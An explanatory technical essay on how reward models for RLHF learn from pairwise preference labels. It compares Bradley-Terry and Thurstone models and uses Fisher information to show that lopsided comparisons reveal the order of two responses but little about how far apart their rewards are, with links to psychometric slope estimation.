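# How little a lopsided pairwise comparison teaches a reward model

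## How a reward model learns from pairwise choices

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. They train it to give higher scores to responses people prefer, then use the scores to train another language model, the policy, which will answer users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

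RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with other methods, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the usual tool for qualities that are hard to define with rules, such as tone, clarity or harmlessness.

### The preference dataset

Each entry in a preference dataset normally holds a prompt, two responses to it and a label for the response that a rater chose. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, take an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. In it, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source. The entry records that the rater preferred the second answer, but not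 whether they found it slightly better or enormously better.

Developers settled on comparisons because people find them easier than scores. One rater may give seven out of ten to a response that another gives five, and the same rater's scores may drift over an afternoon. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that comparisons don't require raters to give consistent absolute ratings.

The format varies. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, labellers ranked several responses to each prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so four ranked responses would give six comparisons. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. That scale contains some information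 about the strength of a preference, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced it to a binary signal before training.

Each label is also a rater's hurried judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. The chosen response can also be bad, since a rater who sees two wrong answers still has to pick one.

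### Two models of choice

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the chance of a choice depends on the difference in quality. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), was after a way to measure things for which no ruler exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two specimens again and again does not always give the same answer, and Thurstone made that inconsistency the basis of the measurement. Each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates from one occasion to the next, with a normal distribution around the specimen's typical value. The judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, where all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount, the chance of preferring specimen $i$ to specimen $j$ is

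$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

In this formula, known as the Thurstone model, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the typical values, in units of one specimen's standard deviation, and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because every comparison involves two fluctuations. If the gap $d$ is instead measured in units of the standard deviation of the difference, the $\sqrt{2}$ drops out and $P = \Phi(d)$.

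Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry came to the same problem from taste tests. Their model of 1952 gives each item a positive "worth" $\pi_i$ and sets

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The formula was not quite new. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing it in 1929 for chess players. Writing each worth as $e^{r}$ turns it into the form that reward models use:

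$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_i$ is the reward. The difference $d = r_i - r_j$ is the log-odds gap, or gap for short. A gap of $d$ means the odds of choosing the better response are $e^d$ to 1.

In both models, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every prediction the same, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the rewards. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the predictions either. Differences in reward are therefore meaningful only between responses to the same prompt, and a reward of 4 for an answer about cooking cannot be compared with a reward of 2 for an answer about tax law.

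Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. One answer gives the right limit clearly. A second gives the same limit in a clumsy paragraph. A third gives a dangerous limit, several times too high. Suppose also that the first answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the second's and 6 higher than the third's. The Bradley-Terry model then implies the following.

| Pair | Gap | Odds for the better answer | Raters choose the better answer |
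|---|---|---|---|
| Correct against clumsy | 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| Clumsy against dangerous | 5.5 | 245 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Correct against dangerous | 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% |

Because reward gaps add, the corresponding odds multiply, so odds of 1.65 and 245 combine to about 403. This restricts the rater behavior the model can describe. For example, no set of rewards could describe raters who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

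Bradley reports that the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models give very similar results in applications. He likens the choice between them to the one between logit and probit curves in biology, two S-shaped curves that are hard to tell apart by eye. The models do differ at the extremes. On the Thurstone curve, a 62% share corresponds to a gap of about 0.31 and a 99.75% share to a gap of about 2.8, roughly nine times as large. Under Bradley-Terry, the second gap is about twelve times the first. For a lopsided pair, one in which raters almost always choose the same response, the estimated gap therefore depends partly on which curve the analyst picked.

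### The training loss

Nearly all reward models for language use the Bradley-Terry form. Training consists of showing the model one labelled pair after another and adjusting its parameters to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the correct answer 0.5 above the clumsy one and the rater agrees, the loss is 0.47. If it scores the correct answer 6 above the dangerous one and the rater agrees, the loss is 0.0025. The loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so if every label for a pair favors the same answer, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

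Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this loss measures, up to a constant, how far the predicted choice probabilities are from the true ones. If some set of rewards can reproduce the true probabilities, minimising the expected loss reproduces them exactly. Otherwise, training moves towards the closest available fit. In both cases the target is a choice frequency, so the gap between two trained rewards estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how reliably raters pick one response over the other.

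*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for any given pair, and nobody can tell from one choice whether the preference rate is 62% or 99.75%. But a reward model computes scores from the text, so thousands of comparisons between clear and clumsy answers all help set the same parameters. Liu and colleagues show that if the text features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, training is logistic regression on the differences in features. Pooling comparisons this way can recover frequencies that no single pair reveals, provided that the pooled pairs are alike and some raters choose the worse response. Thurstone took this last condition for granted, remarking in passing that psychological scales rest on comparisons between things people can barely tell apart.

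### Why the size of a gap matters

If developers used a reward model only to rank responses, the size of the gaps would be irrelevant. But the policy's training depends on it. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective, in which $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this stage of training, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

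The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. This penalty discourages the policy from producing strange text that exploits errors in the reward model.

In the exact solution to this problem, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds between any two responses to a prompt by $e^{d/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the clumsy one by 1.65, and a gap of 6 multiplies its odds over the dangerous one by 403. Suppose that the reward model has learned a gap of 3 where the true one is 6. It still ranks the answers correctly, but the factor falls from 403 to 20, so the dangerous answer appears about 20 times as often, relative to the correct one, as it would with the true gap. Real training algorithms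 only approximate this solution, so these numbers are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Log-odds gap and stakes

So far "size" has meant the log-odds gap, which measures how consistently raters choose one response over the other. It could also mean how much the difference between two responses matters, regardless of what share of raters notice it. We call this second sense "stakes".

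Raters can agree equally often on two pairs with very different stakes. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one pair in which the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error, and another in which one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both pairs the same gap. A gap of 6 correctly reflects how often raters agree, but it doesn't measure whether the worse response could hurt someone.

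A comparison can also have high stakes and a gap near zero. In one of Bradley and Terry's own examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in only one comparison out of ten, and the other chose it in seven out of ten. The pooled result, eight out of twenty, looks like mild indifference, but the judges disagreed. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the related point that a single rater's forced choice leaves the same record whether the rater found the comparison clear, found it weighty but felt torn, or thought it too trivial to matter.

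Even leaving harm aside, the share of raters who choose an answer need not reflect how much better they think it is. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also from 1927, describes three handwriting specimens, each harder to judge than the one before. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, yet the difference between B and C is 1.5 times as large as the difference between A and B, because judges' impressions of C vary more. Raters' impressions of a dense technical answer may well vary widely too, so they could see a large difference on average between it and another answer and still split more than they would over two short, plain answers.

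The size of an improvement matters because a policy cannot improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with a choice between two models over three prompts. One model removes a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 in their made-up units. The other makes small improvements on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one. They use cases like this to prove that no algorithm given only "this one is better" labels can pick the most preferred model in every possible situation. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion even for unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. Both results are worst-case theorems, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does in ordinary datasets.

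A label comparing the correct answer with the dangerous one reliably shows which is better, since a rater would get it backwards only about once in 400 tries. It is poor evidence that the gap between them is 6 rather than 4 or 9, because all three gaps produce almost the same labels. Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, quantifies this weakness. The label carries no information about whether someone who follows the dangerous answer may end up in hospital, except insofar as raters agree more when the stakes are higher.

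Whether preference datasets understate large differences in quality and safety therefore depends on two questions. The first is the statistical question of whether reward models learn gaps that are too small when nearly every rater agrees. The second is whether agreement among raters can be used to measure harm, which would remain a question even if reward models learned every gap perfectly.

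## How much one comparison reveals about the size of a gap

If the gap between the correct and dangerous painkiller answers is 4, raters choose the correct one 98.2% of the time. With a gap of 6 the figure is 99.75%, and with a gap of 9 it is 99.99%. Fisher information measures how little one label helps distinguish these gaps.

### The information in one Bradley-Terry label

Let $y = 1$ if the rater chooses the better response and $y = 0$ if the rater chooses the worse one, and let $p = \sigma(d)$ be the chance that $y = 1$. The log-likelihood of a candidate gap $d$ is the logarithm of the probability that this gap gives to the label the rater produced:

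$$\ell(d) = y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

This is the training loss with its sign reversed. An analyst looking for the best-fitting gap moves $d$ in whichever direction raises $\ell$, so the slope of $\ell$ measures how hard a label pushes the estimate. When $d$ changes, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, a property of the logistic function. The slope is therefore

$$\ell'(d) = y(1-p) - (1-y)p = y - p$$

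A label for the better response pushes the gap up with force $1-p$, and a label for the worse response pushes it down with force $p$. At the true gap these pushes cancel on average, because the upward one comes with probability $p$ and the downward one with probability $1-p$. Fisher information is the variance of the push:

$$I(d) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

$I$ also measures how strongly the data correct a mistake. If the analyst's candidate gap is too high by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the data push it down with an average force of about $I\varepsilon$, so when $I$ is tiny, they barely correct the error.

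Information from independent labels adds up. With $n$ labels on the same pair and $n$ large, the standard error of the best estimate, roughly its typical miss, is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. The information per label is never more than 0.25, the value at an exact tie. Substituting the logistic formula for $p$ gives

$$\frac{1}{I(d)} = e^{d} + 2 + e^{-d}$$

so for large gaps the information falls like $e^{-d}$, and each extra unit of gap multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.7.

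| Gap | Raters choose the better response | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.0452 | 89 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.0177 | 226 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.00665 | 602 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.00247 | 1,622 |

The correct and clumsy answers, with a gap of 0.5, need 17 labels for this precision. The correct and dangerous answers, with a gap of 6, need about 95 times as many. The target is half a unit for both pairs because the policy's training depends on absolute errors. With $\tau = 1$, an error of half a unit changes the policy's odds between two responses by a factor of 1.65, whatever the true gap. The pairs would rank differently if each gap had to be estimated to within, say, 10% of its own size.

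Almost all the information about a large gap comes from the rare comparisons in which the rater picks the worse response. At a gap of 6, a choice of the correct answer contributes a gradient of 0.0025 to the estimated gap, and a choice of the dangerous answer contributes −0.9975. Raters choose the dangerous answer about once in 404 comparisons, and those choices account for 99.75% of the Fisher information. Of the 1,622 labels in the last row of the table, about four on average will favour the dangerous answer, and the whole estimate depends on that count. A few mistaken clicks could double it, so labelling errors are unusually harmful here.

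The lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* summarize the point as "surprise drives learning" and warn that comparisons with a clear winner contribute little. A real reward model has many parameters instead of one gap, but the factor $p(1-p)$ still weights each comparison. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) therefore recommends pairs whose win probabilities are not too close to 0 or 1, as long as the pairs also differ from one another in many ways.

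Treating an even split as the most informative case assumes that raters noticed whatever separates the two responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who don't always notice. The log-odds of their choice are $\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference they would see after careful thought and $\beta$ is how much attention they pay to it. One label then carries information $\beta^2 p(1-p)$ about $\Delta$.

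Suppose a fourth painkiller answer reads well but leaves out a deadly interaction with another drug. Careful raters would put it 6 below the correct answer, but hurried raters with $\beta = 0.1$ prefer the correct answer only 65 to 35. The labels measure their log-odds gap of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 well, but each label provides only 0.0023 units of information about the difference of 6, slightly less than a label on the openly dangerous answer. This calculation assumes the analyst knows $\beta$. Xing proves that if $\beta$ is unknown, no number of labels can distinguish a small difference from a large one that raters overlooked.

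### The same calculation for the Thurstone model

For any curve that links the gap to the choice probability, the information is the squared slope of the curve divided by $p(1-p)$. The Bradley-Terry slope is itself $p(1-p)$, which is why the formula came out so simple. The Thurstone slope is the normal density $\varphi(z)$, where $z$ is the gap in standard deviations of the difference, so

$$I(z) = \frac{\varphi(z)^2}{\Phi(z)\,[1-\Phi(z)]}$$

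The information equals 0.637 at $z=0$, 0.131 at $z=2$ and 0.0146 at $z=3$. For large $z$, the upper tail $1-\Phi(z)$ is close to $\varphi(z)/z$, so the information is close to $z\varphi(z)$. Because the density contains $e^{-z^2/2}$, the information eventually falls faster than it does in the Bradley-Terry model, where the decline is exponential.

The information at a tie is 0.637 for Thurstone labels and 0.25 on the log-odds scale, but the two values differ only because they use different units. Stretching the Thurstone scale until both curves have the same slope at a tie makes one unit of $z$ correspond to $\sqrt{8/\pi}$, or about 1.6, log-odds units. Information per squared unit then shrinks by the square of that factor, so 0.637 becomes exactly 0.25. The table uses this matched unit, with a target standard error of 0.5.

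| $z$ | Matched gap | Raters choose the better response (Thurstone) | Information about $z$ | Labels needed, Thurstone | Labels needed, Bradley-Terry at the same gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.637 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 84.1% | 0.439 | 23 | 29 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 97.7% | 0.131 | 78 | 105 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 99.87% | 0.0146 | 699 | 488 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 99.997% | 0.000566 | about 18,000 | 2,375 |

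Up to a matched gap of about 4.2 the Thurstone model needs fewer labels, and beyond that it needs more, soon many more.

Whether a lopsided pair is less informative under Thurstone than under Bradley-Terry depends on whether the analyst holds the gap or the share of raters fixed. At a matched gap of 6, a Thurstone label carries less than a quarter of the information of a Bradley-Terry label. If 99.75% of raters prefer the better response under both models, the Thurstone label carries 3.8 times as much. At equal shares, the divisor $p(1-p)$ in the information formula is the same for both models, and only the slope differs. The Thurstone curve reaches 99.75% at a matched gap of about 4.5, where it is nearly twice as steep as the Bradley-Terry curve is at 6. At a matched gap of 6, the Thurstone curve is almost flat, and raters pick the worse response only once in about 11,800 comparisons.

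Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive both curves from the same model of how raters judge, which helps explain why the curves differ. Each rater judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model, and if it follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model. A rater picks the dangerous answer only when their biases favor it by more than the gap in true value, and differences in bias that large are far rarer under a normal distribution.

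With the best choice of scale, the two curves stay within about 0.01 of each other in probability, so it is hard to check which one describes real raters. Most of the evidence that could distinguish them comes from the rare cases in which a rater chooses a clearly worse response.

### From an error in probability to an error in reward

The loss of information also shows up when an analyst starts from an estimated probability and converts it into a gap. The conversion is $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose slope is $1/[p(1-p)]$. A small error in the probability therefore turns into an error in the gap of

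$$\text{error in } d \approx \frac{\text{error in } p}{p(1-p)}$$

If the estimated share is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the gap for the clumsy answer, at 62%, moves by about 0.004. For the dangerous answer, at 99.75%, the same error gives a gap of 5.7 if the estimate is too low and 6.5 if it is too high.

Lopsided pairs do have one advantage, which is that their probabilities are easier to estimate. With 100 labels the standard error of the share is about 4.8 percentage points for the clumsy answer and only 0.5 for the dangerous one. The conversion more than cancels this, because it multiplies the first error by 4.3 and the second by 405. The standard errors of the gaps come out at 0.2 and 2.0, exactly as the Fisher information predicts. (The 2.0 is itself optimistic, since 100 labels on the dangerous pair would be unanimous 78% of the time.)

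In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of the same work, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) extend this to neural networks. Their reward model reads an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a prompt and its response. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, its predicted probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate. They then derive a guarantee about rewards by dividing the bound on the probability error by $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$, where $\tilde p$ lies between the true probability and the predicted one. This guarantee becomes very weak as $\tilde p$ nears 1, and they conclude that developers should compare responses that are relatively close in reward.

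Other theoretical work either encounters the same small divisor or rules it out by assumption. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. No gap can then exceed 1, so $p(1-p)$ never drops below 0.197 and the conversion inflates errors by a factor of five at most. That inflation is harmless, but the assumption excludes every pair on which more than 73% of raters agree. The error bounds in *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) allow a wider range, but they include a constant that equals $e^{R}+1$ for the Bradley-Terry model, where $R$ is the largest possible gap, and this constant is 404 when $R = 6$.

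Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study the setting where developers keep collecting labels on the policy's latest responses as it trains. They say this division is why the guarantees for earlier methods required exponentially more labels as the range of rewards grew. They also argue that the problem lies in the methods themselves, not just in the proofs. If a developer keeps comparing the policy's new responses with those of a weak older model, the new response wins nearly every time, even when it is mediocre, and the labels give little guidance on how to improve it. Their own method periodically replaces the older model with a better one, and they prove that the number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the range. The exponential growth therefore comes from comparing responses at opposite ends of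 the reward range, rather than from the wide range itself.

### Twenty unanimous labels

Developers rarely have 1,622 labels on one pair. Suppose they have 20, and all 20 raters chose the correct answer over the dangerous one. The standard-error formula is useless here, because the best-fitting gap is infinite. An analyst can still ask which gaps are compatible with what happened. A gap of $d$ produces 20 labels in agreement with probability $\sigma(d)^{20}$:

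| True gap | Chance that 20 raters all choose the better response |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in 13,000 |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 9 | 99.8% |

The 95% lower bound is the gap at which the chance of all 20 judgments agreeing is exactly 5%. That requires $p = 0.05^{1/20} = 0.861$, which is a gap of about 1.8. With any smaller gap, the chance would be below 5%. There is no upper bound, because a larger gap only makes unanimity more likely.

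The 20 labels therefore rule out a gap like the one between the correct and clumsy answers. They are only 1.05 times as likely under a gap of 9 as under a gap of 6. The lower bound rises slowly with more labels, reaching 4.2 with 200 unanimous labels and 6.5 with 2,000, or about 2.3 units for each tenfold increase. As long as the raters stay unanimous, there is no upper bound.

Analysts who need a finite estimate often add half a vote to each side. Xing does this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two language models. Twenty votes to none becomes 20.5 to 0.5, or odds of 41 to 1, which gives an estimated gap of 3.7. When the votes are unanimous, the estimate depends only on how many people voted, so the same pair of answers would have given 2.4 with five votes and 6.0 with 200.

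The correction did little harm in Xing's data. Each comparison there was between two models over many prompts, with at least 100 decisive votes, and the largest log-odds were only about 1.8. Two individual responses can be much further apart, and they typically get a single label in a preference dataset.

### Evidence about which response is better

Everything so far has concerned the size of the gap. For the question of which response is better, lopsided pairs are the easy ones.

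Suppose an analyst knows that two responses are $d$ apart but not which one is ahead. If a rater chooses response A, that choice was $e^d$ times as likely if A is the better response as it would be if B were. The label multiplies the analyst's odds on A by $e^d$. Sometimes the rater picks the worse response and the odds move the wrong way, so the average gain in log-odds for the correct order is

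$$d\,(2p-1) = d\tanh(d/2)$$

Xing derives the same expression, which equals 0.12 for the clumsy answer, where the gap is 0.5, and 5.97 for the dangerous one, where the gap is 6. A label at the larger gap is about 49 times as strong as evidence of which answer is better, but it gives only about 1/95 as much information about the size of the gap.

| | Correct against clumsy (gap 0.5) | Correct against dangerous (gap 6) |
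|---|---|---|
| Chance that one label favours the better answer | 62% | 99.75% |
| Labels for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time | about 43 | 1 |
| Labels to rule out a tie with 90% reliability | about 175 | 6 |
| Labels for a standard error of 0.5 on the gap | 17 | 1,622 |

The 175 comes from a formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026), by which a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level takes about $2.63/(p-0.5)^2$ judgments. This test is stricter than a majority vote because the analyst has to rule out a tie. The formula is an approximation for small preferences, so the 6 in the other column comes from a direct count. Six raters would all agree only about 3% of the time if the answers were truly tied, and they would all choose the correct answer over the dangerous one 98.5% of the time.

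The single label in the second row is 99.75% reliable because the pair is lopsided, but someone who sees only that label doesn't know the pair is lopsided. The same label could have come from the clumsy pair, where it would be wrong 38% of the time. A few agreeing labels remove most of that doubt.

Large gaps also make the ranking after training more reliable. A moderate error in the estimated rewards can easily swap two responses that are 0.5 apart, but it will seldom swap two that are 6 apart. Pukdee and colleagues trained on both the original scores and a version that kept their order but spaced them evenly, so that no two were very close. The evenly spaced version produced substantially more accurate rankings, particularly with little data, and the improvement was greatest on the pairs with the smallest differences.

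This helps explain an experiment by Sun and colleagues that seems to contradict their own advice to compare responses close in reward. They used an existing reward model in place of human raters to score ten responses to each prompt. In one condition they built each training pair from the two middle-ranked responses, and in another from the best and the worst. They then tested each trained reward model by using it to pick the highest-scoring of 500 responses to a new prompt. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to improve the chosen responses. Comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in reward, helped a great deal in that condition and made less difference when the pairs were already diverse.

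Their theoretical advice was about recovering the size of gaps, but picking the best of 500 responses uses only the ranking. Raters often put similar responses in the wrong order. In one calculation that assumes normally distributed rewards, Sun and colleagues find that raters label only 67% of pairs correctly when a prompt's responses have a standard deviation of 1 log-odds unit. With ten times the variance, the figure rises to 84%. They also found that randomly chosen pairs of responses to the same prompt were about as close in score as the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets may contain many comparisons too close to be good evidence of order.

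Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any rescaling that preserves the ranking leads to the same choice of response. That is true when a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, but under the standard RLHF objective the policy's odds depend on the size of each gap. A developer using that objective needs to know the size as well as the order, and for the dangerous answer, one more label adds almost nothing to what the developer knows about the size.

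## What near-ties and clear wins teach about the whole reward scale

A reward model computes every reward with the same parameters, so labels on other pairs also affect its estimate of the gap between the correct and dangerous painkiller answers. Some of those labels are far more useful for estimating the gap than labels on the pair itself.

### Information about many weights

The mathematics is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum, $r = w^\top \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w$ is a list of weights. In a real reward model, the features come from the last layer of a language model. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a small open model.

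For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the features of the better response minus those of the worse one, so that the gap is $d_i = w^\top\Delta_i$. With a single gap, the slope of the log-likelihood was $y-p$. With many weights it becomes $(y_i-p_i)\Delta_i$, and its covariance, summed over all the labels, is the information matrix:

$$\mathcal{I}(w) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$$

The outer product $\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$ is a square table of the products of every two feature differences. With enough labels, the inverse of $\mathcal{I}$ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so the estimated gap for any pair with feature difference $v$, including pairs no rater has seen, has a variance of about $v^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}v$. Each label adds information along only one direction, so a model with 4,096 features needs at least 4,096 suitably varied comparisons before $\mathcal{I}$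 has an inverse.

A comparison is highly informative when its outcome is uncertain, which makes $p(1-p)$ large, and the responses have very different features, which makes the outer product large. *Reviving The Classics* illustrates the first requirement with a chess game between a world champion and a newcomer, which reveals little about either player. But comparing two nearly identical responses also reveals little, because their features hardly differ.

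The two requirements conflict. Suppose the painkiller answers have just two features, clarity with weight 0.5 and accuracy with weight 5.5. The clumsy answer is one unit less clear than the correct one. The dangerous answer is as clear as the clumsy one but one unit less accurate, so the reward gaps are again 0.5, 5.5 and 6. A hundred labels comparing the correct and clumsy answers give an estimate of the clarity weight with a standard error of 0.21, while a hundred comparing the clumsy and dangerous answers give an estimate of the accuracy weight with a standard error of 1.57.

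If we replace the dangerous answer with one whose limit is only moderately too high, making it half a unit less accurate than the better answer, the gap falls to 2.75 and $p(1-p)$ rises about fourteenfold. Information about the accuracy weight also depends on the square of the feature difference, which has halved, so each label carries about 3.5 times as much of it as before. If the difference were only a tenth of a unit, each label would carry less information than a label on the dangerous answer.

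### Direction and scale

We can write any set of weights as $w = s\,u$, where $u$ is a vector of length one that gives their direction (the proportions between them) and $s$ is a positive number that gives their scale (their overall size). The ranking of responses depends only on $u$. Changing the reward scale $s$ multiplies every gap between rewards by the same factor.

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers, one of them a unit clearer and the other one-eleventh of a unit more accurate. Accuracy must then weigh eleven times as much as clarity. The weights could be 0.5 for clarity and 5.5 for accuracy, or 1 and 11. Both sets rank all responses in the same order, but the first puts the dangerous answer 6 below the correct one and the second puts it 12 below. More labels on the tied pair would make the eleven-to-one ratio more precise, but they couldn't show which set is right, because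 the tied answers get equal rewards under both.

To find which pairs do measure the scale, hold the direction fixed and ask how a gap responds to the logarithm of $s$. Every gap is proportional to $s$, so a small increase of $\varepsilon$ in $\log s$ raises a gap of $d$ by about $d\varepsilon$. The information about $\log s$ is therefore the information about the gap multiplied by $d^2$:

$$I(\log s) = d^2\,p(1-p)$$

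Errors in $\log s$ are proportional errors, so a standard error of 0.1 means knowing the scale to within about 10%.

| Gap | Raters choose the better response | Information about $\log s$ per label | Labels to know the scale to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 1,702 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.439 | 228 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.283 | 354 |
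| 6 | 99.75% | 0.089 | 1,126 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | about 22,000 |

The derivative is zero when $d\tanh(d/2)=2$, which holds at a gap of about 2.4, where 91.7% of raters agree. The peak is broad, and any pair on which between 75% and 98% of raters agree provides at least half the maximum information.

A label comparing the correct answer with the dangerous one, a gap of 6, carries more information about the scale than a label comparing the correct answer with the clumsy one, a gap of 0.5. Estimating the larger gap to the same absolute precision takes 95 times as many labels, but a 10% error in the scale changes that gap by 0.6 and the smaller one by only 0.05, so the error is easier to detect in the larger gap.

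The table assumes that the analyst already knows the direction of the weight vector, meaning the proportions between the weights. When the same labels have to determine both direction and scale, the scale estimate can only get worse, so near-ties can improve it indirectly by helping to determine the direction. A dataset made only of near-ties would give a good ranking but almost no information about the scale.

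A uniform error in the scale may not matter much to the policy. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the odds between two responses depend on $d/\tau$. If the reward model halves every gap, the developer can halve $\tau$ and get the same policy. Developers who choose $\tau$ by looking at the policy's responses may make this correction without knowing it. But no single $\tau$ can correct a reward model that gets a gap of 0.5 right and shrinks a gap of 6 to 3, so developers need to know whether the scale is the same for small and large gaps.

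### How psychophysicists estimate a slope

Hearing and vision researchers met the same problem long before reward models existed. They present a signal at different strengths and fit a psychometric function, an S-shaped curve that relates strength to the share of correct responses. The curve's position gives the threshold, and its slope corresponds to the reward scale. *QUEST*, an early adaptive method, placed each new trial at the current estimate of the threshold, and *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes how later researchers extended this approach to estimate the slope as well.

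Testing at the threshold, the midpoint of a psychometric curve, doesn't help estimate the curve's slope. Shen and Richards (2012), in *A maximum-likelihood procedure for estimating psychometric functions*, show that the expected variance of the slope estimate goes to infinity there. The variance has a minimum on each side of the midpoint, and they call these minima "sweet points". For a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 100% and has a known midpoint, they lie where 91.7% and 8.3% of responses favour the same option, as on the reward scale.

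The result barely depends on the choice of curve. Lisi's *Adaptive maximum-likelihood estimation of psychometric slope* gives the formula for the variance of the slope estimate under a normal curve. Without random responses, this variance is smallest about 1.57 standard deviations from the midpoint, where 94% of responses agree. That is a gap of 2.5 on the matched scale used earlier to compare the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models. Lisi also finds that the best points move closer to the midpoint when some responses are random.

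Experimenters who want to estimate both the threshold and the slope can compromise. In 1971, Harry Levitt suggested placing trials one standard deviation on either side of the midpoint. By the same formulas, this gives about 69% of the maximum information about the threshold and 72% of the maximum about the slope.

In *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992) tested how well the slope of a psychometric curve can be estimated from trials placed to find its threshold. They simulated 1,000 runs per condition from curves with known slopes. With only 50 or 100 trials per run, the estimated slopes were too steep in every condition. In one 50-trial condition, an estimate of 1.0 corresponded to a true slope of about 0.57. Some short runs gave infinite slopes because the simulated listener performed at chance at one signal level and perfectly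 at the next. With at least 200 trials, the estimates were mostly accurate.

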